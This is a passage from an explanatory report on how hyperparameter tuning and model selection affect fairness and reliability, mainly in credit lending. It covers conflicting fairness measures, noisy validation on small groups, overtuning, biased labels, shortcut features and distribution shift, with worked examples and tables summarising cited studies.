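Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods for reducing bias with ordinary training on seven image datasets, and tuned each method separately on each dataset. Many of the methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. It would be easy to read this as support for tuning by accuracy, but they did not choose the ordinary model that way. They picked the configuration with the smallest distance to an ideal point:

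distance = √[(best accuracy for A − accuracy for A)² + (best accuracy for B − accuracy for B)²]

"Best" means the highest accuracy that any configuration reached for that group. In the example with 9,000 and 1,000 applicants, the ideal point is 91% for A and 84% for B. The first configuration is 8 points from it and the second is 1 point away, so the rule picks the second, regardless of group size. The benchmark therefore supports ordinary training combined with a fairness-aware choice of configuration, which differs from tuning for accuracy alone.

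It also helps developers decide what to tune. The optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness. Network depth, batch size and weight decay had weaker or less consistent effects. This qualifies Hall and colleagues' results on depth and weight decay.

A second benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), compared fairness methods that act before, during and after training, with nearly all hyperparameters kept at their defaults. It used models trained on artificial records that a differentially private program had generated from real ones. Methods that adjust a finished model's predictions, for example by changing decisions for people close to the cut-off, gave the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Developers who can't run a new search could start there, but such methods usually require knowing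 a person's group at the time of the decision, which Perrone and colleagues warn may invite legal challenges.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Somebody has to pick a fairness measure before using any of these methods. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) lists more than a dozen. Equal opportunity and equalised odds compare how the model treats people from different groups who would really behave the same way. Other measures start from the model's decision, such as predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in every group.

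These requirements conflict when groups repay at different rates. Suppose that, in both groups, a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, which satisfies equalised odds exactly.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 56 | 40 |
| Approved and would default | 6 | 10 |
| All approved | 62 | 50 |
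| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 80% |

Demographic parity fails by 12 points and predictive parity by about ten. To achieve predictive parity without turning away applicants who would repay, the lender would have to approve about four defaulters in group B instead of ten. The false positive rate for B would then be about 9%, compared with 20% for A, so equalised odds would fail. The approval rate for B would also drop to about 44%, moving the lender further from demographic parity. Better tuning can't resolve this, because equalised odds and predictive parity can't both hold as long as the groups repay at different rates and the lender approves some people who default.

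Narrowing the accuracy gap between groups can also conflict with improving accuracy for the worse-served group. On one face dataset in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, a method that penalised differences between groups reduced the gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but it also lowered the worse-served group's accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2%. With random data augmentation, the worse-served group did at least as well as with ordinary training across the seven datasets, but the gap widened on five of them because the other group gained more.

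For this reason, Tan and colleagues add a rule that no group may do worse than under the ordinary model. The rule prevents levelling down, but it also protects any advantage the larger group already has. In the example with 9,000 and 1,000 applicants, a lender that started from the first configuration could not move to the second, because group A would lose one point, even though group B would gain eight.

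Perrone and colleagues say that picking the right definition of fairness "cannot be delegated to an automatic agent in practice", and that people should decide. A search can show how much each group gains or loses under each option, but people have to judge whether a gain of eight points for group B justifies a loss of one point for group A. They also have to choose which groups to compare, as the result for Black women in COMPAS shows, and how large a gap to accept.

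The consequences of a prediction can narrow the choice of score. Cruz and colleagues compare false positive rates when a positive prediction hurts someone, as in fraud detection, and true positive rates when it brings help, as in school funding. They leave the final trade-off to the model's "stakeholders", a term that covers both the bank and the people it refuses. Islam and colleagues point out that the people affected by such systems are often far from the laboratories that design them. In a bank, the managers responsible for lending and compliance should decide, partly because the law may expect them to look for a less discriminatory model. Otherwise, whoever sets up the search decides by choosing the score.

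## Building the validation set: noise, small groups and biased labels

After choosing a score, developers must estimate it from a limited number of people, some of whose recorded outcomes may be wrong or missing. A search over many configurations can then select one that scored well by chance, or one that repeats past prejudice. A larger validation set reduces the effect of chance but does not correct prejudice in the labels.

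### Why the best score is too good to be true

Suppose all 100 configurations in a search have a true error rate of 10%, and developers test each one on 200 people. The measured rates will differ by chance. Their typical distance from the truth is the standard error:

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*] = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Here *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of people. The search keeps the configuration with the lowest measured error rate. If the 100 measurements were independent, the lowest would typically be about 5 points below the true rate, so the chosen configuration would seem to make half as many errors as it does. With 1,800 people, the standard error is 0.7 points and the gap is less than 2 points.

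A validation set of 2,000 people could easily contain 1,800 from a majority and 200 from a minority. The overall error rate is fairly reliable, but the minority's error rate is three times as noisy as the majority's. Rates calculated on only part of the minority are noisier still. If 20 of the 200 would default and a model wrongly approves half of them, the standard error of its false positive rate for the minority is 11 percentage points.

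Tuning for overall accuracy can miss a real improvement for the minority. A configuration that cut the minority's error rate by five percentage points and changed nothing for the majority would lower the overall error rate by only half a point, less than that rate's standard error.

A fairness-aware search can make the opposite mistake and act on an improvement that isn't real. Suppose every configuration is wrong for 10% of the majority and 15% of the minority. If the measurements were independent, two or three of the 100 configurations would show a gap of less than half a point. The search would pick one of them, and the developers might conclude that they had closed the gap when it was still five points.

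Developers also tend to try more configurations than they count. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that choices about preparing the data, such as how to fill in missing values, are hyperparameters too. People often try several options by hand without realising that this is tuning, so they don't report it or allow for it. Trying three ways of filling in missing values and four sets of input variables turns 100 configurations into 1,200. With a validation set of 200 people, the best of 1,200 configurations would look about 6 points better than it really is, compared with 5 points for the best of 100.

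### Why shared validation data help

These examples assume independence, so they overstate the problem for most real searches. Developers normally test every configuration on the same people. If those people happen to be easy to predict, all the configurations look better and their order stays the same. Only luck that differs between configurations can affect which one is chosen.

Similar configurations also make many of the same mistakes. If the measurement errors of each pair of configurations have correlation ρ, the overestimate in the winner's score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the 5 points for the group of 200 become a little over 2.

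An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the remaining exaggeration is often small. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models. They chose configurations once on the validation set and once on the test set, which textbooks forbid. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 photographs and by up to 2.8 points on a small text task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the average increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

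When the researchers tuned all the models on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal models swapped places. But each search tried only 30 random configurations, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that learn from earlier scores, such as Bayesian optimisation, could produce larger effects. They did not measure results for groups of people. If a bank has to state how many people in a minority its model wrongly refuses, an inflated score is a problem even when the best model is chosen.

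### Overtuning

An inflated score does not affect the choice if it flatters every configuration equally. Overtuning occurs when the search abandons a better configuration for a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define it after *t* configurations as

overtuning = test(λ*ₜ) − min over *s* ≤ *t* of test(λ*ₛ)

where λ*ₛ is the configuration with the best validation score among the first *s*, and "test" is its error on new data. The definition counts only configurations that held the lead at some point. A better one that never led the search does not enter into it.

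Suppose the first configuration has an error of 12% on new data. The search moves to one with an error of 10%, and then to one that scores better on the validation data but has an error of 10.5% on new data. The overtuning is half a point, a quarter of the two-point improvement the search had found. If the last configuration had an error of 12.5%, the developers would have done better to keep the first one.

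Schneider and colleagues re-analysed the records of seven earlier tuning studies to find out how often overtuning happens. About 60% of the runs showed none, and roughly another 10% lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10% of the runs, the final configuration was worse than the first.

These shares leave out about 38.5% of the runs, in which the test score never improved by as much as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues excluded them because a loss measured as a share of the improvement means little when there is almost no improvement. But this also removes every run in which the first configuration was the best and the search moved to a worse one, so the 10% is not the share of all searches that do harm. The results also varied widely by study, from almost no overtuning in one to overtuning in more than half of the runs in two others.

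One of the seven studies varied the conditions systematically, so it shows which ones change the risk. It covered 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The table converts Schneider and colleagues' estimates into odds. The elastic net is a linear model with two penalties, and CatBoost, like XGBoost, uses boosted trees.

| Change | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
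|---|---|
| Elastic net to neural network | 3.3 |
| Elastic net to XGBoost | 3.8 |
| Elastic net to CatBoost | 5.0 |
| 500 records to 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 records to 5,000 | 0.53 |
| Single split to five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| Single split to five repeats of five-fold cross-validation | 0.62 |

The flexible learners overtuned more often than the linear model, which fits the bank's concern about them. When they overtuned, they also lost a larger share of their improvement. But in two of the other studies, boosted trees were relatively resistant and neural networks were more vulnerable. A learner that overtunes more can still be the most accurate choice, because the measure compares each search only with its own earlier results.

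Lengthening the search raised the odds of overtuning at first, but the effect levelled off. Searches scored by AUC or log loss overtuned more often than those scored by accuracy, but when they did, they lost a smaller share of their improvement.

The danger is easiest to see when there is very little data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) describes models that predict the results of cutting material with a jet of water and abrasive. Tuning improved two models whose default settings suited the problem badly, but it raised a third model's error from 0.432 to 0.504 millimetres. The third model first fitted a physical formula and then corrected the formula's errors. Each fold had about 16 validation points, which were too few to choose that model's settings reliably.

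Schneider and colleagues did not measure outcomes for groups, so any link between overtuning and fairness is an inference. The inference is plausible for a search that relies partly on a minority's error rate. If the validation set includes 200 people from the minority, that error rate is based on fewer cases than the smallest datasets in the table, even if the whole set contains thousands. A search for overall accuracy relies mostly on the majority, and the study does not show whether overtuning in that search would hurt one group more than another.

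### Overfitting a fairness score

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how developers can end up with a model that looks fair only on the data they used to check it. The term, short for discrimination-hacking, comes from p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until chance produces a significant result. D-hacking can be deliberate, but developers who want a fair model can also do it by accident.

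Black and colleagues used the Fairlearn software package to train four kinds of model to approve men and women at similar rates. They used two datasets, 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston and the German credit data, and split the data at random into training and test sets ten times. The table gives the difference between men's and women's approval rates in percentage points. The last column shows results from the one split where logistic regression had its smallest gap.

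| Data and learner | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Boston, logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Boston, random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Boston, support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| German, decision tree | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| German, logistic regression | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| German, random forest | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| German, support vector machine | 8.1 | 5.0 |

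On the Boston data, logistic regression had an average gap about twice that of any other model, but a developer who happened to use that one split would have judged it the fairest. The German result is less striking because the four averages differ by only about one point and logistic regression was hardly the worst choice.

Much of the German gap may be noise. Each test set had only 200 people. If 140 were men and 60 were women, a model with a true approval rate of 75% for both would show an average gap of about five points. The gap is measured as an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

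Black and colleagues changed the split, not the hyperparameters, so their experiment does not measure how much a hyperparameter search would overfit. A search over many configurations on one split can similarly favor a configuration by luck, although testing them all on the same people should limit this. The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses additional datasets for tuning, because repeatedly checking the approval gap on the same data can make the final estimate unreliable.

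Ordinary training can overfit fairness as well. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS and compared the gap between men and women in the training data with that in new data. The gap was larger in new data for ordinary training and for all three fairness methods, especially when the training data covered few people. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced this difference between training and new data, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

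### When the labels repeat past decisions

Besides being too few, labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of grades used to measure students' ability. If teachers gave students from one group lower grades than equally able students from other groups, a model that predicts grades well will underrate that group's ability.

Suppose a validation set contains 200 applicants from a minority group, of whom 140 are good credit risks. Past staff distrusted people from one district and recorded 30 of those 140 as bad risks. One configuration identifies everyone's true risk, while another reproduces the staff's decisions exactly.

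| Result for the 200 applicants | Identifies true risk | Repeats staff decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 100% | 85% |
| True positive rate on recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate on true labels | 100% | 79% |
| False positive rate on recorded labels | 33% | 0% |
| Approved | 70% | 55% |

The search scores configurations only against the recorded labels, so it picks the second one by 15 points. Measuring equal opportunity would not help, because the 30 wronged applicants are recorded as bad risks and refusing them leaves the true positive rate at 100%. Equalised odds might make matters worse, since the better configuration appears to approve a third of the minority's bad risks. Approval rates are the only figures in the table that don't depend on the labels, and they at least show that the two configurations treat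 the minority differently.

A larger validation set would only make the search more certain of the wrong choice, and cross-validation would not help either.

Errors can make a model unfair even without a pattern like that of the distrusted district. Suppose staff wrongly marked down one in five good risks from the minority at random. A minority applicant with a 60% chance of being a good risk would then have only a 48% chance of being recorded as one. With a cut-off of 50%, the model that is most accurate on those records would refuse this applicant but approve a majority applicant with the same true risk. Decisions about applicants far from the cut-off would not change.

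#### Accuracy on corrected labels

If the labels are biased, the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy may be an artefact of how developers measure accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using artificial data and COMPAS. COMPAS has no perfectly unbiased labels, so they treated recorded reoffending as the truth and changed some labels to imitate prejudice against one group. This gave them biased labels for training and unbiased ones for checking the results.

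The researchers trained a series of models on the biased labels, each time giving more weight to equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the original ones, where their advantage over ordinary training grew as the researchers added more bias.

For this test, Wick and colleagues resampled COMPAS so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. When they kept the original, unequal rates, fairness at first reduced accuracy even on the original labels, and improved it only once the added bias was large enough. Equalising predictions therefore corrects an error if the groups' true rates are equal, but can introduce one if they differ. Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to decide which assumption fits their case.

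Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experiments lacking. The result shows what can happen under stated assumptions, not how biased the labels in any real dataset are. But it undermines a common argument against fairer models, that they are less accurate. Before a bank rejects a configuration for being two points less accurate, it should check how its staff produced the labels.

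### Applicants without an outcome

A bank can avoid relying on staff opinions by training its model on whether borrowers repaid, but it knows this only for the people it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Zhou and colleagues call it a huge issue because, without the missing outcomes, a lender "cannot even measure fairness" fully.

Suppose two configurations make identical decisions about everyone the bank approved in the past. Of 100 minority applicants whom staff turned away, 80 would have repaid. The first configuration would approve all 100 and the second none, but their validation scores are equal because none of these people are in the validation set. If past staff were stricter with the minority, more of its members are missing from the set, and those who remain may be unusually safe borrowers whose records are little help in predicting whether the others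 would repay.

One remedy gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the missing ones. If staff approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant of that kind counts as ten. This corrects the average if the records contain everything that influenced both the staff's decisions and repayment. It can't help with kinds of applicants that staff never approved.

*Don't Throw it Away!* warns that the weights also increase the noise. If 100 applicants count once each and ten count ten times each, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted applicants. One default among the ten changes the result as much as ten defaults among the other 100.

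Lenders also use reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that links those applicants to the approved ones. A bank could observe the outcomes directly by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

Approval rates can still be measured without outcome data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) gives this as one reason to use them when looking for a less discriminatory model. Approval rates can show that a configuration refuses a larger share of one group, but not how many of those refusals are mistakes.

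### Remedies and their costs

**Repeated cross-validation** is the best-supported defence against overtuning, and it matters particularly for small groups. If the whole dataset contains 1,000 people from a minority, holding out a fifth of the data leaves 200 of them for validation, while cross-validation eventually tests on all 1,000. For an error rate of 10%, the standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points to about 0.9. Repeating the process with new splits reduces the variation caused by how the data is divided, but the estimate is still based on the same 1,000 people.

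Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation require 25 training runs per configuration instead of one. Developers can reduce the computation by dropping weak configurations after a few runs. Drawing a new split for each configuration takes less computation, but Schneider and colleagues found that it slightly increased overtuning overall, although it reduced overtuning when the search used AUC and a single split.

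**Sampling by group** puts more of the minority into the validation set. With 1,800 people from one group and 200 from another, and an error rate of 10% in both, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points. With 1,000 from each, it is 1.3 points. The theory of Laakom and colleagues points the same way for training data, since their upper limit on how much a gap can grow between training and new data depends partly on

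1 ÷ (*n*₀ + 2) + 1 ÷ (*n*₁ + 2)

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the group sizes. For a fixed total, this is smallest when the groups are equal. Developers must then reweight the validation results to recover the overall error rate for the real population. They also have to find the extra people. A bank with only 1,200 minority customers that used 1,000 for validation would have 200 left for training, and the model would probably serve that group worse.

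**Confidence intervals** are very easy to calculate, and Black and colleagues recommend them for fairness measures as well as accuracy. With measured error rates of 10% for 1,800 people and 15% for 200, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to ten points, so there may be no gap to fix or a very large one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. An ordinary interval is also too optimistic if developers calculate it on the same data they used to choose the model.

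An untouched test set avoids that problem, but it becomes another validation set if developers return to tuning because they dislike the result. Sauer and colleagues note that simple cross-validation doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate after tuning. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias without a permanent test set by repeating the entire search inside each training portion. With 100 configurations and five folds at both levels, it takes 2,500 training runs, compared with 500 for simple cross-validation.

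A test set also uses up data. In a 2018 study that Schneider and colleagues cite, Lévesque found that reserving an extra set for the final choice of configuration made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. The loss is likely to be greatest for small groups. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could hold hidden test data, replace the data regularly and require developers to record every analysis they tried.

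Of these remedies, only **audited labels** address prejudice in the records. An auditor can re-examine a sample of past decisions without seeing the applicant's group, or compare staff judgments with later repayment where that data exists. This takes skilled labour, and the auditors may share the original staff's assumptions or work from files that omit relevant facts. An audit also has sampling noise. If staff mislabelled 10% of a group's files, an audit of 200 would estimate that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to choose between configurations that differ by one point.

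## Choosing among near-equal models and testing them under changed conditions

Even with trustworthy labels, the leading configurations often have validation scores that differ too little to matter. These near-equal models may still make errors on different people and react differently when conditions change. Developers who choose only by the top score leave both to chance.

### Same score, different mistakes

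Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people may make the same mistakes or completely different ones. In the second case, they disagree about 20% of people. If most of those people belong to one group, the choice between the models matters a great deal to that group.

Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, use the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to illustrate how models with the same overall accuracy can differ by class. A network with 94% accuracy could get 94% right in every class, or 100% in nine classes and 40% in the tenth. They don't expect the second case in practice, but they point out that even small differences in per-class accuracy can mean many missed diagnoses when a medical model serves a large population.

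To see how large the differences are in practice, they trained the network CheXNet 50 times. It looks for 14 kinds of abnormality, or findings, in chest X-rays. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same hyperparameters. Only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, differed between runs, and it changed only the order in which the network received the training images.

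Overall performance barely varied among the 50 models. Forde and colleagues compared their AUCs for each finding, and the widest range was 0.0227. They then set a cut-off for each model and finding and calculated the true positive rate, or detection rate, for men and for women. The largest gap between the sexes was 0.2892, or about 29 percentage points. For a single finding, the gap varied by as much as 0.2258 between models.

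These figures show variation between training runs, not an effect of hyperparameters, which were the same for all 50 models. They may also overstate the typical problem. Forde and colleagues included findings with little more than 50 test examples for each sex. If a model detects half of 50 affected men and half of 50 affected women, the gap between the two detection rates has a standard error of 10 points, and the 29-point gap was the largest of a great many. The cut-offs also differed between models, which affects detection rates but not AUC, and a stricter cut-off can lower the detection rate more for one sex than for the other. Still, all 50 models were tested on the same patients, so retraining alone changed which patients the system would have missed.

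A single run therefore gives an unreliable estimate of a configuration's group gap. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If developers train two equally fair configurations once each, the gaps will typically differ by about 7 points. With five runs of each, the averages will typically differ by about 3 points. Averages help developers choose a configuration, but a bank normally deploys the model from a single run, so it also has to measure that model's gap. Forde and colleagues suggest that combining several runs into an ensemble might even out the differences, but they left this for later work.

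### Why the development data can't settle the choice

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification is a main reason models often perform worse than expected in use.

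One of their medical cases concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained 15 networks on the records of 703,782 patients to predict it in advance, using three network designs with five random seeds each. On held-out records, the networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall.

Hospital records reflect hospital routine as well as illness. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, so the time of the test helps to predict the outcome. But that pattern may disappear if the hospital reorganises its laboratory. D'Amour and colleagues changed the times and mix of laboratory tests in the records and reran the networks. Some predictions flipped between "at risk" and "not at risk", and the number that flipped depended on the random seed. The networks relied on hospital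 routine to different degrees, which their original scores did not show.

#### How a search comes to prefer a shortcut

A search among near-equal models can favor the one that will fail, which is worse than choosing blindly. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors use to mark suspicious lesions.

Suppose half of the lesions in a clinic's photographs are malignant, and doctors have marked 95% of the malignant ones and 5% of the benign ones in ink. One configuration classifies lesions by their appearance and is right 90% of the time. Another uses only the ink and is right 95% of the time, so the search picks it. At a clinic that never marks lesions, the ink model would classify every lesion as benign. Its accuracy would fall to 50% and it would miss every cancer, while the other model would still be right 90% of the time.

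The validation photographs come from the first clinic, where ink is as informative as it was in the training set, so more photographs from that clinic would only confirm the ink model's lead. A developer who checked the unmarked cancers separately would find that the model misses all of them. But if the doctors had marked every cancer and nothing else, there would be no exceptions to check.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the problem as a product of three factors:

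P(*y* | *x*) = [P(core | *y*) ÷ P(core)] × [P(*a* | *y*, core) ÷ P(*a* | core)] × P(*y*)

Here *y* is the label, "core" stands for the features that really indicate the label, such as the lesion's appearance, and *a* stands for any other attribute, such as ink. For a marked lesion whose appearance gives no clue, the first factor is 1, the middle factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and P(*y*) is 0.5, so the model estimates a 95% chance of cancer. At a clinic where the marks have nothing to do with the diagnosis, the middle factor should be 1 and the chance of cancer 50%.

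Yang and colleagues use the formula to distinguish four ways in which new data can differ from the training data:

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute goes with the label in the training data but not later, like the ink.
- **Attribute imbalance.** The training data contain few examples with some attribute, such as membership of a small protected group.
- **Class imbalance.** One label is rare in the training data, as fraud is among account applications.
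- **Attribute generalisation.** The training data contain no examples at all with some attribute, such as a new hospital or a group that the bank has never served.

A lender's data might contain a spurious correlation if one broker had screened its customers carefully during the years the data cover. Those customers would rarely have defaulted, so a model that used the broker's name to predict defaults would score well on every split of the data. If the broker later relaxed its checks, the same model would approve too many of the broker's customers.

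### When accuracy carries over to new conditions

The Wells Fargo argument holds, in part, that tuning for accuracy neglects robustness. The best evidence against this claim comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). In *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar data and on changed data. In many cases the models fell close to a single line when one accuracy was plotted against the other, so a model that did better on familiar data also did better on changed data.

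The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on changed data that the line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A newer collection of the same ten classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
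| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Logistic regression and other older methods fell on the same lines as modern networks. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, the training algorithm and training time, models moved along these lines but not away from them. In such cases, tuning for accuracy also improves performance under changed conditions, even though developers never measure it. The satellite result is especially relevant to gaps between groups because it concerns accuracy in the region that each model served worst.

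Most models still lost accuracy on the changed data, so a good validation score helps to rank models but does not show how well any of them will do on such data. The high R² values were also calculated across models ranging from poor to excellent. The best few, which are the models developers have to choose between, can still differ by a point or two.

#### Why the line holds, and when it should not

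Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for a problem with two classes. Each class forms a cloud of points, and the new conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α and the spread within them by γ. For a linear model, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that gets 90% on familiar data gets about 81.5% on the changed data, and one that gets 95% gets about 87.5%, so the better model stays ahead.

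The theory also allows the clouds to move, but only in a random direction unrelated to the model. Such a direction hardly ever lines up with the features a model uses when there are very many inputs, but it can when there are few. If the clouds move by as much as the spread within them in any one direction, the formula for 100,000 inputs is accurate to within 0.009 on the stretched scale, with 95% probability. For 20 inputs, the margin is 0.61. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about a loan table with 20 columns, where a model with 90% accuracy could end up anywhere between 75% and 97% even if α and γ are both 1.

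The assumption fails when a model relies on a shortcut. When a clinic stops using ink, the data change in exactly the feature that the ink model relies on. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can also fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change.

#### The known exceptions

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments is Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides in different ways. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

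Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs produced a second exception. R² was only 0.44 with ordinary noise, which is independent for each pixel, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same patterns of correlation as the photographs.

The wildlife photographs are a partial exception. Pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay during the final training also seemed to affect the relationship. Accuracy on familiar data did not fully reflect this hyperparameter's effect on robustness.

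Whether accuracy carries over therefore depends on how the conditions change. Developers can't tell from the original validation set whether their case is like the satellite images or the tissue slides, so they need at least some data from elsewhere. Since none of these experiments used loan records, the question remains open for lenders.

### Selecting by the worst-served group

Conditions can change even if every applicant's chance of repaying stays the same. The mix of applicants may shift, for example when a bank opens branches in new districts. A small shift can reverse the overall accuracy ranking of the two configurations compared earlier, one with accuracies of 91% for group A and 76% for group B and the other with 90% and 84%.

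| Group B's share of applicants | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 84.0% |

The first configuration leads only while group B makes up less than about 11% of applicants, so a very small change in the customer base would end its lead.

A developer who does not know the future mix can prepare for the worst one. That is a population made up entirely of the group the model serves worst, so the rule becomes

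chosen model = arg min over *f* of [max over groups *g* of the expected error of *f* on group *g*]

Yang and colleagues examined this way of choosing models by training more than 10,000 of them, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods improved accuracy for the worst-served group under only some of the four kinds of change. The successful methods relied on validation data with group labels to choose the final model.

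Many organisations do not have those labels. Yang and colleagues found that selecting the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well as a substitute. Developers can do this because they always know the class of each validation example. The method can work when a model's failures are concentrated in one class. For example, if a model neglects a rare disease and most of the patients it misses come from one group, selecting for better detection of the disease will also help that group. But worst-class accuracy would not expose the ink model, which does equally well on both classes at the first clinic.

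Selecting by worst-class accuracy would have failed as a substitute in the bank-account fraud study by Cruz and colleagues. The ordinary searches returned models that correctly classified at least 95% of honest applicants but caught only about 68% of the frauds. Fraud was therefore the worst class, and selecting by its accuracy would have meant selecting by recall, as those searches already did. This would have missed the gap between age groups, which was among the honest applicants.

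#### What a better worst case can cost

Yang and colleagues also found that raising accuracy for the worst-served group can worsen other measures, including worst-case precision.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people detected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 19 of 950 (2%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Worst-class accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision of a positive result | 61% | 32% |

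The second model has far better worst-class accuracy, but two thirds of the people it flags are healthy. Whether that is acceptable depends on the follow-up, since an operation is a much greater burden than a second blood test.

Chance is also a larger problem when developers select models by their accuracy on the worst group. CheXpert, one of the chest X-ray collections in the comparison, has 167,093 training images, and the smallest group has 506 of them, or 0.3%. If the group has the same share of the 22,280 validation images, its accuracy is measured on about 67 images. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error would be 5.6 percentage points, too large to distinguish most competing configurations. The distance rule in Tan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is less affected by chance because it uses both groups' accuracies instead of only the lower one, but it also needs group labels.

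### Whether a fair configuration stays fair

Banks retrain their models as new data arrive, often with the old settings. Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, tested whether what developers learn about the fairness of configurations in one year still holds in a later one. They used US census data from 2014, 2015 and 2018 and five kinds of learner. For each year, a search program tried many configurations and recorded the resulting group gap, defined as

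gap = (difference in true positive rates + difference in false positive rates) ÷ 2

By this measure, the credit model that Verma and Rubin studied would have a gap of 7.5 points, because its true positive rates were equal and its false positive rates differed by 15 points.

Robles Herrera and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the gap from the hyperparameters alone. The table shows R² for their best method, an ensemble of regression trees. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. "None" means the predictions were no better than assuming every configuration has the average gap. Discriminant analysis is a simple learner that assumes the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution.

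| Learner and trait | Within 2014 | From 2014 to 2015 | From 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, sex | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Discriminant analysis, sex | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, race | 0.83 | 0.62 | None |
| Discriminant analysis, race | 1.00 | 0.58 | None |
| Support vector machine, sex | 0.96 | 0.54 | None |
| Support vector machine, race | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
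| Random forest, sex | 0.87 | None | None |
| Random forest, race | 0.95 | 0.39 | None |
| Decision tree, sex | 0.85 | None | None |
| Decision tree, race | 0.94 | None | None |

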